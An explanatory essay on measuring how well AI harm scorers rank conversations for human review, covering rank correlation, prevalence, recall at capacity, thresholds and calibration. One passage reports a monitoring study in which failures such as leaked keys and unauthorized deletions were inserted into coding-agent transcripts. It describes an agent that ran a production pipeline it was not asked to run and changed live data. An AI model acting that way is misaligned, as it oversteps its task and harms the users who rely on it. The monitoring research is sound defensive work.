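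The bootstrap can serve the same purpose if both coefficients are computed on the same transcripts in each draw and their difference is recorded. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) provides paired tests that also work with tied ratings and yes-or-no labels.

A paired test doesn't always find a difference. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small open models graded 300 responses, and their scores had a rho of 0.258 and 0.303 with the human average. The researchers concluded that the second model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed better with people on how to rank the responses. But the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.48 with each other, and a rough paired test gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the 0.045 gap could easily be chance. There is much stronger evidence that the models differ in the size of their errors. Qwen's scores were off by 18.6 points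 on average and the other model's by 27.7, and the intervals around those averages don't come close to overlapping. On this evidence, a team that needs only an ordering has little reason to prefer Qwen.

### P-values

Statistical software usually prints a p-value next to rho. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a study of cancer images, gives the usual formula:

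t = rho × √((n - 2) / (1 - rho²))

The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the true correlation were zero. It therefore tests whether the scorer is unrelated to the human ratings, and hardly anyone would consider using a scorer that bad. With 40 items, any rho above 0.31 has a p-value below 0.05, and with 1,000 items, any rho above 0.06 does. GPT-5's rho in Bloom has a p-value of 0.002, but a scorer with that rho puts about one pair in three in the wrong order.

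*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) correlated several models' scores for university essays with human ratings on several criteria, and only one result was significant. Claude 3.5 had a rho of 0.27 for originality, with a p-value of 0.027, which implies a sample of just under 70 essays and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.48. Even this result may be luck, because about one test in twenty gives a p-value below 0.05 when there is no correlation. The researchers sensibly called the correlation weak and concluded that none of the models was reliable.

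A more useful check is whether the whole interval lies above a minimum chosen in advance. If a team needs a rho of at least 0.70, Opus 4.1 passes and Sonnet 4.5 doesn't, although both have tiny p-values.

### Words such as "strong"

Many readers judge a coefficient by a rule of thumb like the one in MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, which describes correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as small, medium and high. By this rule, GPT-5's 0.47 in Bloom is almost high.

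Researchers who validate scorers use words like "strong" and "acceptable" in very different ways. Gupta and colleagues describe most of their eleven models as acceptable and name only GPT-OSS-120B and o4-mini as less suitable. Burkert and colleagues use "strong" for correlations of 0.78 and 0.79. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether models favor their own answers, highlights completeness and helpfulness as the qualities on which models tracked human judgments more closely, with rho above 0.4.

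The *Play Favorites* result also shows why one set of labels can't fit every task. The models did better on qualities where the human annotators agreed more. Noise in the human ratings caps the coefficient at a different level for each task, so 0.5 may be near the best possible result for one type of harm and poor for another. The consequences of errors differ too. A rho of 0.6 might be very useful to a team that now reads conversations in the order they arrive, but a decline for a team whose current scorer reaches 0.8.

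Comparing coefficients on the same items is more informative than any label for a coefficient's size. A team can compute rho for the new scorer, its current scorer and one additional person, all against the same reference ratings.

### The share of harmful items

A coefficient describes a scorer on a particular sample. If the sample changes, rho can change a great deal even if the scorer stays the same.

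This is easiest to see when the reference is only a verdict of harmful or harmless. Suppose a share p of the conversations is harmful and the scorer never gives two conversations the same score. Rho then depends on just two things, p and the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful conversation outscores a random harmless one:

rho = √3 × √(p(1 - p)) × (2 × AUC - 1)

For a large sample, the formula follows in four steps.

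1. Replace each score with the share of conversations that score lower. These rank shares spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation is 1/√12.
2. Code the human verdicts as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Their standard deviation is √(p(1 - p)).
3. A harmful conversation outscores on average half of the harmful ones and a share of the harmless ones equal to the AUC, so its average rank share is p/2 + (1 - p) × AUC. For a harmless conversation, the average is (1 - p)/2 + p × (1 - AUC). The difference between the two averages simplifies to AUC - 1/2.
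4. The covariance of the rank shares and the verdicts is p(1 - p) times that difference. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the formula.

| Share of harmful items | Rho if AUC is 0.75 | Rho if AUC is 0.95 | Rho if AUC is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

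A scorer with an AUC of 0.95 has a rho of 0.78 when half the conversations are harmful and 0.16 when 1% are. At 1%, even a scorer that ranks every harmful conversation above every harmless one has a rho of only 0.17 (last column), because most of its ranking is among harmless conversations, which the verdicts don't rank.

The scorer with the higher published rho can therefore be the worse one. The mediocre scorer, with an AUC of 0.75, gets 0.43 on a balanced sample, while the much better one gets 0.34 on a sample with 5% harmful items. Similarly, a team that validated its scorer on a balanced sample and then measured a rho of 0.16 on live traffic might think the scorer had broken down, even though it was working exactly as before.

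For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest remedy is to report the AUC. Walz and colleagues propose a coefficient that also covers graded ratings. Rho divides the covariance of the two sets of ranks by the product of their standard deviations, while the new coefficient divides it by the variance of the human ranks alone. It equals rho when no ratings or scores are tied. When the human ratings are yes or no, it equals 2 × AUC - 1, which is 0.90 for the better scorer in every row of the table.

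They also show how rho and the AUC are related when ratings have no ties. Each possible cutoff in the human ranking gives an AUC, with everything above the cutoff counted as harmful, and a weighted average of these AUCs equals (1 + rho)/2. The middle cutoff gets the most weight, and a cutoff that separates off the worst 1% gets only 4% as much, so rho depends little on how well the score identifies the very top of the ranking.

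### Range restriction

Graded ratings have a similar problem, which statisticians call restriction of range. Conversations are harder to rank by harm when they are all about equally harmful than when they differ widely.

The correlation between scores and human ratings can fall even when the scorer's errors stay the same size, because it also depends on how much the ratings vary. Suppose the correlation is 0.86 in one sample and the relationship is roughly a straight line. Differences in the ratings then account for 0.86², or 74%, of the variance in the scores, and the scorer's errors account for the other 26%. If a second sample has half the spread in ratings and errors of the same size, the 74 falls to a quarter of its value, or 18.5, and the 26 is unchanged. Differences in the ratings now account for 18.5/44.5, or 42%, of the variance, and the correlation is about 0.64.

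Most translations in Burkert and colleagues' benchmark get high scores, so for their validation they drew equal numbers from four score bands to cover the whole scale. The average Pearson correlation between pairs of human raters was 0.71 over all 300 translations, but only between 0.38 and 0.55 within single bands.

The drop was far larger for the three models used as scorers. The average correlation between them was 0.83 overall and 0.08, -0.20, -0.23 and 0.47 within the four bands, even though 85% to 99% of their paired scores within each band were no more than one point apart. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers defined the bands by the average of the three models' own scores. When that average can hardly vary, a higher score from one model has to go with a lower score from another, which pushes the correlation below zero. The human figures therefore better show the effect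 of range restriction alone.

Burkert and colleagues describe their balanced sample as a more stringent test than everyday scoring. This is probably right for the share of scores within one point, since close agreement is easy when most translations are near-perfect. But the balanced sample is more likely an easier test for the correlation, because translations that vary widely in quality are easier to rank correctly.

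Bloom's 40 transcripts came from across the score range too, so the 0.86 applies to a sample with many clear cases at both ends. This choice is reasonable, since a random sample might have contained hardly any serious misbehavior. But a company that used the same scorer on ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, should expect a lower coefficient.

The effect can also appear inside a triage pipeline. If a lightweight filter first removes the obviously harmless conversations, the main scorer ranks only the suspicious ones. Its rho on those will be lower than on all traffic, but the lower figure measures how well it does its task in the pipeline. A team can raise rho without improving the queue by padding its validation sample with small talk and recipes.

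### Mixing types of harm

A sample that combines several types of harm can also produce a high rho for a scorer that distinguishes little beyond the type of harm. Suppose half the conversations are about rude jokes and half are about weapons, and people rate every weapons conversation as worse than every joke. A scorer that ranks all the weapons conversations above the jokes, but orders the conversations within each topic at random, has a rho of 0.75.

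The jokes occupy the lower half of the ranking and have an average rank share of 0.25, while the weapons conversations average 0.75. Both averages are 0.25 from the middle, so the topic contributes 0.25², or 1/16, to the covariance between scores and ratings. The random order within topics contributes nothing. The variance of the rank shares is 1/12, so the rank correlation is 1/16 divided by 1/12, or 0.75.

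If a score ranks k types of harm correctly but orders conversations at random within each type, rho is 1 - 1/k² when the types are equally common and never overlap in severity. That gives 0.89 for three types and 0.94 for four, even though the score can't tell a dangerous conversation about weapons from a history lesson about them. Real types of harm do overlap, so differences between types usually raise rho by less than this. A team can check for the effect by computing rho within each type.

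Computing rho separately for each type leaves few items in each. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, computed rho for each model and type of task instead of for each grading criterion, because small samples within a criterion gave unstable results. That was a reasonable choice, but the pooled figure may partly reflect that some criteria get higher grades than others. Bloom's 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviors, which leaves three or four for each, far too few for a separate rho. If some behaviors had higher grades than others in that sample, part of the 0.86 could come from telling the behaviors apart.

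Pooling can also make a scorer look worse than it is on each type. Suppose fraud and harassment conversations are equally harmful on average, and a scorer orders each type perfectly but gives every fraud conversation a higher score than any harassment conversation. Rho is 1 within each type but only 0.5 overall. How serious this fault is depends on how the company organizes review. If specialist teams work through separate queues, each team gets a perfect order. In a single queue, reviewers would read trivial frauds before severe harassment, so the overall rho of 0.5 is the relevant figure.

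### Items and systems

Some studies report how well a scorer ranks whole systems, such as chatbots or search engines, by their average scores. A scorer can do this well even if it is unreliable on single items.

*DepreSym* (Pérez, Parapar and colleagues, 2023) had three people judge whether 21,580 sentences from Reddit posts showed that the writer had a particular symptom of depression, then gave GPT-4 the same instructions. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the people was 0.57 when a sentence counted as relevant if at least two of the three said so, and 0.38 when all three had to agree. GPT-4 marked 7,051 sentences as relevant, and all three people agreed with it on only 2,296 (33%).

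The sentences came from a competition between 37 search systems. Pérez and colleagues ranked the systems once by the sentences on which all three people agreed and once by GPT-4's labels. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.86, so about 93% of the pairs of systems were in the same order in both. Replacing GPT-4's labels with one person's gave a tau of 0.94 to 0.98, but each person had an advantage because their own judgments were part of the official labels.

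A lower correlation on single responses can be enough for ranking systems, because random errors largely cancel out when scores are averaged, as disagreements did in the category averages of *DisaBench*. Suppose a scorer has a correlation of 0.30 with human ratings of single responses, and differences between chatbots account for 5% of the variation in those ratings. If the scorer's errors are independent, the correlation between the chatbots' average scores and their average human ratings would be about 0.72 with 200 responses per chatbot and about 0.91 with 1,000.

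Use of the system-level correlation is appropriate for choosing a model. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) used it to test whether automated scores ranked models as human raters did. The study then looked separately for the excerpts on which the scorer and the human raters disagreed most, which the averages would have hidden.

In triage, only the item-level correlation matters, because reviewers open one conversation at a time. A dangerous conversation with a low score stays unread even if a harmless one has a score that is too high by the same amount. A company could reasonably use a scorer with an item-level correlation of 0.30 to identify which of its chatbots produces the most harm, but it would need a much better scorer to decide which conversations reviewers read.

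## What the coefficient says about the top of the review queue

Rho and tau measure how well a scorer ranks a whole sample, from the worst item to the mildest. Reviewers see only the top of that ranking, so a scorer can have a very high rho or tau and still send them none of the serious cases.

Suppose people have ranked 1,000 conversations by harm. The worst five are serious, and reviewers have time for 50. One scorer, the *burying scorer*, puts the five serious conversations at ranks 501 to 505 and keeps the other 995 in the human order. Another, the *top-five scorer*, puts the five first, in the right order, and shuffles the rest at random.

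The burying scorer ranks each of the five conversations 500 places too low, so reviewers read none of them. These errors add 5 × 500², or 1,250,000, to the sum of squared rank differences. Another 500 conversations each move up five places and add 12,500. Rho is therefore 1 - 6 × 1,262,500/(1,000 × 999,999), or 0.992. The scorer reverses only 2,500 of the 499,500 pairs, so tau is 0.990.

The top-five scorer has an expected rho of about 0.015 and an expected tau of 0.010, although reviewers read all five items. About 95% of shuffles give a rho between -0.05 and 0.08.

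The serious conversations have little influence on tau because they appear in only 1% of the pairs. A scorer that put them at the bottom but ranked the rest correctly would still get a tau of 0.98.

These two scorers are extreme, but search-engine researchers have found milder versions of the problem in real data. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) compares the official ranking of systems in a search competition with one that took less work to produce. Tau was 0.733 over all the systems and 0.955 among the ten worst. Among the ten best it was -0.378, which means the second ranking put most pairs of them in the opposite order from the official one.

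Overall accuracy can hide the same weakness. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, tested two AI tools that assign emergency patients to five levels of urgency. Across 10,030 cases, the better tool chose the right level or one level too urgent 86% of the time, but it rated 67% of the most urgent patients too low. Almost all of these errors were by a single level, so a hospital that sees the top two levels quickly would still reach most of those patients in time. The other tool rated 85% of the most urgent patients too low, and 45% by at least two levels, which is far more dangerous.

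### Precision and recall at capacity

The most direct remedy is to measure what reviewers will find. If they can read K items,

precision at capacity = serious items in the top K / K

recall at capacity = serious items in the top K / all serious items

The burying scorer has a recall and precision of 0. The top-five scorer has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, which is the highest precision possible with only five serious conversations to fill 50 places. Anthropic's team used the same measures for its harm tiers, but calculated them from flags rather than places in the queue.

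Both measures need a value for K and a cutoff between serious items and the rest. Neither depends on the order within the top K, so if K is at least 50, a serious conversation at rank 50 counts as much as one at rank 1.

Recall at capacity becomes less useful when serious items outnumber the places in the queue. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 720 answers, half of them wrong, to questions about finance and science, and allowed 144 reviews. Even a perfect queue could catch only 144 of the 360 wrong answers, or 40%. A queue ordered by estimated risk of error caught 39.5%, and one that also considered how easily a reviewer could correct each error caught 40%. The second queue contained about 102 errors with a definite correction and the first only about 43, a difference that recall barely reflects. Dividing recall by its highest possible value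 would at least show that both queues were close to the limit. The paper also recommends reporting results at several capacities, such as 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the items.

The second queue was worse in another respect. Park and colleagues gave each type of error a weight for its impact, from 1 for a wrong number to 3 for a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. With these weights, the second queue left about 12 percentage points more of the total unreviewed, because the easy corrections were often minor ones. The corresponding measure for harm scores is

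severity-weighted recall = total severity of the top K items / total severity of all items

Severity-weighted recall needs weights that represent amounts of harm, which a rating scale doesn't provide. People who rate one conversation 7 and another 1 haven't said that the first is seven times as bad. The weight for harmless conversations should also be zero. If five serious conversations each have a weight of 10 and 995 harmless ones each have a weight of 1, reading all five serious conversations and 45 others gives a severity-weighted recall of 9%.

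In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. No classifier could find most of the hateful tweets without flagging many harmless ones, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, which makes the scores useful for triage. Rho would have made the scores look useless, because even a perfect ranking has a rho of only 0.09 when 0.29% of the items are harmful, by the formula that relates rho to the AUC.

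Tonneau and colleagues then simulated review with the number of moderators that Twitter had reported for each language. Recall at capacity ranged from about 1% for Spanish to 25% for German. The same commercial model scored both languages, and its average precision, a measure of ranking quality, was higher for Spanish (0.28) than for German (0.12). The difference in recall therefore came from the numbers of moderators and tweets, which no rank correlation measures.

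They also ranked tweets by a combination of hatefulness and early engagement, and measured the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that review would prevent. Preventing 80% of that engagement would cost an estimated 7.9% of the company's revenue, while finding 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 16.6%. Because a few tweets get most of the attention, a team that cares about exposure can achieve more with the same staff.

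Ties at the review limit complicate all these measures. Suppose 30 conversations score 10 and 80 score 9, and reviewers can read 50. They read all of the first group and a random 20 of the second. If three of the five serious conversations score 10 and the other two score 9, the expected number found is 3 + 2 × 20/80, or 3.5, and expected recall is 70%. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) handles ties at the limit this way. It adds that the number of errors found rises in a straight line as capacity increases within a tied group because of the random draw, so the rise doesn't validate the ranking at each capacity.

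Reviewers may also ignore the queue's order. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit moderators, some prioritized reports from people over automated flags, while others worked from oldest to newest but took severe issues first. If reviewers choose which items to open, recall at capacity describes what they could find, and the team needs to check what they opened.

### Measures that weight the top

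Several measures keep the whole ranking but count mistakes near the top more heavily. Discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, gives each item a gain for its importance and reduces that gain the further down the item appears:

DCG = sum over all items of gain / log₂(rank + 1)

NDCG is a ranking's DCG divided by the DCG of the ideal order, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking. If each serious conversation has a gain of 1 and the rest have 0, NDCG over the top 50 is 0 for the scorer that ranks every serious conversation below the top 50, and 1 for the scorer that ranks them all in the top five.

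NDCG depends on the gains and the cutoff. With a gain of 10 for serious conversations and 1 for all others, the burying scorer gets 0.33 over the top 50 and 0.86 over the full list, because hundreds of mild conversations each add a small amount. The discount also suits a person who may stop reading at any point. If reviewers always finish the 50, the order within them makes little difference, but NDCG falls from 1 to 0.30 when the five serious conversations move from first to last. This penalty makes sense when delay adds to the harm. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) describes one such case, a harmful post that collects views while it waits for review.

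Yilmaz and colleagues proposed average-precision correlation, or AP correlation, as a version of tau that gives more weight to the top. For every item after the first, one takes the share of the items above it in the scorer's list that really belong above it, then averages these shares:

AP correlation = 2 × (average share in the right order) - 1

Suppose one ranking of eight items misorders the top four and another misorders the bottom four, with five reversed pairs in each. Tau is 0.643 for both, but AP correlation is 0.24 for the first and 0.77 for the second. AP correlation has the same expected value as tau when mistakes are spread evenly over the list, so a gap between the two suggests whether the mistakes are concentrated near the top or the bottom.

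However, AP correlation doesn't detect the burying scorer. The five serious conversations have low shares, but these are only five of the 999 shares in the average. The items above them are in the correct order among themselves, so AP correlation is 0.990, the same as tau. The original measure also assumed no ties, but Urbano and Marrero later developed two versions that allow them.

Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, weights each pair of items, usually by 1/(rank of the first item) + 1/(rank of the second). He computes tau twice with these weights, using the ranks from a different list each time, and averages the two results. He tested this on measures of how central a Wikipedia page is in the network of links. Two of these measures had a plain tau of 0.92 but a weighted tau of 0.28, and their top 20 lists had no pages in common.

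The choice of weights is a matter of judgment. When Vigna made them fall more slowly, the results were almost the same as with plain tau. When they fell much faster, four of the five measures had correlations of 1.00 with one another, because only the first few pages still counted. With the usual weights, the burying scorer gets 0.84 and the top-five scorer about 0.31. Basing the weights on the human ranks alone, which suits a fixed reference, lowers the burying scorer's result to 0.69, but it still scores higher than the top-five scorer when it should score lower.

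| Measure | Burying scorer | Top-five scorer (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.992 | 0.015 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| AP correlation | 0.990 | 0.03 |
| Weighted tau | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| AUC, serious against the rest | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| NDCG over the top 50, serious items only | 0 | 1.00 |
| Precision at capacity | 0% | 10% |
| Recall at capacity | 0% | 100% |

The AUC separates the two because it doesn't depend on how the other 995 conversations are ordered among themselves. But it also doesn't account for review capacity. If a scorer put the five serious conversations at ranks 51 to 55, its AUC would be 0.95 and reviewers would still read none of the five.

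### What a reviewer can find in limited time

Shing, Resnik and Oard (2020), in *A Prioritization Model for Suicidality Risk Assessment*, allowed for differences in reading time, which a count of items ignores. They wanted to rank Reddit users by suicide risk so that clinicians with little time would find as many people in danger as possible. They argued that a measure for this purpose should reward putting high-risk people first, give more weight to the top of the list, favor placing the quicker case first when two people are equally at risk, and produce a number that clinicians can interpret.

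They built on time-biased gain, a measure from search-engine research. It simulates a clinician who works down the list, reads a summary of each person, sometimes opens the person's posts and sometimes flags the person as high-risk:

time-biased gain = sum over people of gain × 2^(-t/h)

Here t is the expected time before the clinician reaches that person, and h is the time by which half of clinicians would have stopped. The gain is 0 for someone not at high risk. For someone at high risk, it is the chance that the clinician opens the posts (0.64) times the chance of then flagging the person (0.77), or about 0.49. The total is a conservative estimate of how many high-risk people a clinician would find. Shing and colleagues extended the measure to include the time needed to reach a revealing post, because one severe case in their data had 1,326 posts and the experts had marked only two of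 them as evidence.

They tested it on 242 people whom experts had assessed, 42 of them at severe risk. With h set to three hours, their best system scored 12.49, compared with 11.70 for a simpler model that showed each person's newest posts first. The difference is a little less than one more person found. Even a perfect ranking would have scored 20.39, less than half of 42, because the simulated clinician overlooks about half of the people in danger.

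The order of the posts mattered more than the order of the people. With the same ranking of people, the score was 9.98 when the clinician saw the oldest posts first, 12.17 with the newest first, and 12.49 when the system chose the order. A rank correlation over people would be the same in all three cases. This suggests that pointing triage reviewers to the worst part of a long transcript may help as much as a better harm score.

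The choice of measure also affected which system looked better. The simpler model scored higher than a variant of the new system on NDCG over the top 20 (69.4 to 68.3, out of 100), but the variant scored higher on the time-based measure (12.09 to 11.70).

Time-biased gain needs realistic reading times and probabilities. Shing and colleagues took theirs from a study of people searching for documents, and planned to replace them with their own measurements. The preference for quick cases can also be a drawback. When two agent transcripts are equally serious, ranking the shorter one first always scores higher, so very long transcripts from a harmful agent would tend to wait longest for review.

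### Labels only for what reviewers read

All these measures require labels that an ordinary review queue doesn't produce, because reviewers label only the items that the scorer put at the top. A team that calculates recall from the reviewed items alone will always get 100%. Rank correlation has the same problem. The burying scorer's top 50 are in perfect order, so rho among the reviewed conversations would be 1.

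Missing labels also favor the current scorer over any replacement. Suppose reviewers found 200 harmful items in the current scorer's top 500. A new scorer's top 500 includes 170 of these, plus 150 items that nobody has read, of which 80 are harmful. If the team treats unread items as harmless, it will credit the new scorer with 170 harmful items when the true number is 250. Reading the 150 items before comparing the scorers would prevent the mistake.

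To estimate recall, the team has to read a random sample of the items below the cutoff. Suppose it receives 100,000 items, reads the top 500 and finds 200 harmful ones. It then draws 1,000 at random from the other 99,500 and finds 2 more.

1. The harmful share of the sample is 2/1,000, or 0.2%.
2. Applied to all 99,500 unread items, this gives about 199 missed cases.
3. Estimated recall is 200/(200 + 199), or about 50%.

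The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two found cases. An exact 95% interval for the share is about 0.02% to 0.72%, or 24 to 717 missed cases, so recall could be between 22% and 89%.

If the sample contained no missed cases, the estimated recall would be 100%, but the interval would still allow for about 366 missed cases and a recall of 35%. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) warns that reporting only the estimate rewards people who evaluate their own system for taking a small sample, because a small sample is less likely to contain a miss. Small samples also overestimate recall on average. In one of Webber's examples, true recall was 25% and the average estimate was 31%. Webber recommends a Bayesian interval, which in the example above would run from about 24% to 82%.

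Reading more items narrows the interval slowly. If the team sampled 10,000 items and found 20, the estimate would still be 50%, with an interval from 39% to 62%. That sample would take as much reading as 20 full queues. The team could spread the reading over time by reserving a tenth of its capacity for random items, provided that the scorer and the traffic stay much the same over that period.

Sampling likely misses more heavily reduces the number of labels needed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small minimum keeps low-scoring items eligible. Each selected item is weighted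 in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the uneven sampling doesn't bias the estimate.

The method works best when most missed cases rank just below the cutoff. Suppose the team reads 500 of the 4,500 items at ranks 501 to 5,000, and 500 of the 95,000 below them. Each harmful item found in the first group represents 9 missed cases, and each one found in the second represents 190. If the team finds 17 harmful items in the first group and none in the second, estimated recall is 57%. Finding just one in the second group would lower the estimate to 37%. A team that suspects its scorer ranks serious cases near the bottom therefore shouldn't greatly reduce the number of items it reads there.

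Pinterest has a language model label the sample, which Dobi and colleagues say costs less than a tenth as much as human labeling. When harm is rare, however, the labeler's false positives can overwhelm the estimate. In the example above, a labeler that wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless items would add about two false finds to the two real ones, and estimated recall would drop from 50% to 33%. Dobi and colleagues correct for this when necessary:

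true share = (measured share - false positive rate) / (labeler's recall - false positive rate)

They also send the positives that most affect an unexpected jump to human experts. A triage team with only four positives could have people check them all. This would catch the false positives, but not harmful items that both the scorer and the labeler miss.

### What rank correlation adds

When serious cases are few, recall changes in large steps. Suppose a team has human ratings for 300 conversations, ten of them serious, and the scorer ranks eight of the ten high enough to be reviewed. Recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 97%. A rho of 0.80 on the same sample has a 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.84. If a small change to the scorer's prompt moves one of these eight conversations just below the review cutoff, recall drops to 70%, while rho hardly changes.

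Rho is steadier because it uses all 300 ratings, including the differences between mild and moderate harm. This makes it useful while a team is still choosing between prompts or models and has too few serious cases to compare them by recall. Using rho this way assumes that a scorer with a better overall order will also do better at the top of the queue. That is plausible when ranking mild and serious cases takes the same understanding of harm, but the burying scorer is an exception, so the team should check the assumption as it collects more serious cases.

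Rank correlation also needs no cutoff, so rho still describes the order of the queue if the number of reviewers doubles or half of them are away. Recall would have to be recalculated for the new capacity. A team can also use rho to test a scorer before it knows how many people will review the results. Teams that score conversations first and act on a fixed score have to choose a score threshold rather than a review capacity.

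When there are very few serious cases, a team can list each one's rank next to rho. For the scorer that buries these cases, the ranks would be 501 through 505, and anyone who knew that reviewers stop at 50 would see that they would miss all five.

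## Scores that trigger action at a fixed threshold

Suppose a scorer rates conversations for harm from 0 to 10, and every score of 7 or more sends an alert to a reviewer. In one week, 400 conversations score 7, 200 score 8, 80 score 9 and 20 score 10, which makes 700 alerts. A newer version of the scorer then rates every conversation one point lower. On the same traffic, the 400 conversations at 7 drop to 6, and only 300 alerts remain. The rank correlation with human ratings does not change, provided no conversation already scored 0.

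How much the lost alerts matter depends on how many were serious. If the serious share is 10% at a score of 7, 30% at 8, 60% at 9 and 90% at 10, the old version's alerts contained 166 serious cases and the new version's contain 126. Precision rises from 24% to 42%, so a team that tracks only its reviewers' verdicts on alerts would think the update had helped. An upward shift in scores can change the number of alerts even more, because more conversations usually lie just below a threshold than just above it. If 900 conversations had scored 6, an update that added a point to each score would have raised the number of alerts from 700 to 1,600.

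A good ranking still matters for a threshold, because no cutoff can separate serious conversations from harmless ones if the scorer mixes them together. But placing the cutoff correctly depends on calibration, which is how closely the scores match the reference ratings in value, not just in order. A well-placed cutoff can also become wrong through drift, which is any change in the scorer's behavior over time.

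### Strict and lenient scorers

Real scorers can differ by much more than one point. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 language models as scorers of coding agents, which write and run software by themselves. The researchers took real coding sessions and had a model insert one failure into each. The failures fell into five types: exposed passwords and keys, exposed personal data, unauthorized deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of other safety and security problems. After the researchers removed implausible results, 2,904 transcripts remained.

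Each scorer read a whole transcript and graded its severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organization). The team told it which type of failure to grade, but not what they had inserted, where, or how severe it was supposed to be. They then compared the grades with reference labels, using Spearman's rho to measure how well the order matched and mean absolute error to measure how many points the grades were off on average.

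Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rho, 0.90, while GPT-5.5 had the lowest mean absolute error. Turning on extended reasoning raised Opus 4.8's rho by only 0.012, from 0.89, but cut its mean absolute error by 0.12 points, from 1.00. For GPT-5.5, only the mean absolute error improved, by 0.05 points. A team that looked only at rho might consider this setting irrelevant, although it could change which transcripts cross a threshold.

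In one transcript, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference label was 8. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the transcript a 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6, and Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 a 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized the violation but gave it a 2, because the fix was correct and the pipeline had finished without errors. Three of these seven scorers would have raised an alert at a threshold of 7, and none at a threshold of 8.

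The Claude models gave lower scores on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave higher ones. These averages don't show whether a model is equally strict across the scale, because it can score mild failures too high and severe ones too low, and the two errors may cancel out.

A single scorer's results also varied by type of failure, by up to about 0.15 in rho and about 0.9 points in mean absolute error. Unauthorized deletions were easier to grade for nearly every scorer, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most. The rubrics define a 7 as comparable harm for every type, which would justify a single threshold. But if a scorer is more lenient on exposed data than on deletions, a data exposure must be more harmful than a deletion to reach the same threshold.

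### Averaging different models

Averaging several runs of one model leaves its strictness unchanged. Apollo's team found that averaging different models worked better, especially for mean absolute error, because a lenient model and a strict one partly offset each other. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 together had a rho of 0.91 and a mean absolute error of 0.85 points. Among groups of three, the best rho was 0.92 and the lowest mean absolute error was 0.82 points. The team chose and evaluated these combinations on the same transcripts, so the figures are upper bounds on the gain.

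All the best combinations used models from different companies, since models from one company tend to make the same mistakes. Within the Claude family, the correlation between two models' errors was as high as 0.78, and between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 it was 0.76. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. If two scorers' errors are equally large and have a correlation of r, averaging their scores multiplies the standard deviation of the error by √((1 + r)/2). With r at 0.78, averaging reduces the random error by only 6%, compared with 29% for independent errors. Part of the measured correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels, because a wrong label gives every scorer an error in the same direction.

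A team that switches from one scorer to an average of several needs a new threshold. If one model scores a transcript 9 and another scores it 4, the average is 6.5, which falls below a threshold of 7 that suited the first model alone.

The study's main limitation is that models produced the reference labels. Several models graded, reviewed and corrected each label, with access to details of the inserted failure. The team revised this pipeline until it matched their own judgment in 99 of 100 transcripts they checked by hand. Despite this agreement, a scorer could still do well partly by sharing the pipeline's biases, and Apollo advises reading the results as relative.

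The dataset also has few transcripts at the top of the scale, with only 45 at a severity of 10. A scorer that raised an alert on 36 of them would have a recall of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 90%. Since the team chose which failures to insert, the number of alerts at any threshold is a poor guide to how many a company would get from real agents. Apollo left yes-or-no decisions to later work.

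### An offset that varies with severity

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated how far chatbots could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its scorer, the older and smaller model GPT-4o-mini, gives two scores from 0 to 100. The defense score rates how well a chatbot holds out when a user presses it for dangerous information over five rounds, so higher is better. The harm score rates how usable a dangerous answer is, so higher is worse. Three human experts provided the reference by grading 50 items on each scale, without seeing the scorer's grades or which chatbot had written the text.

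| | Defense score | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Rho with the experts' average (95% interval) | 0.78 (0.62 to 0.88) | 0.63 (0.38 to 0.79) |
| Offset (scorer minus experts) | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Limits of agreement | -28 to +75 | -14 to +50 |
| Median offset, items the experts called safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Median offset, borderline items | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Median offset, unsafe items | +46.0 | +2.3 |

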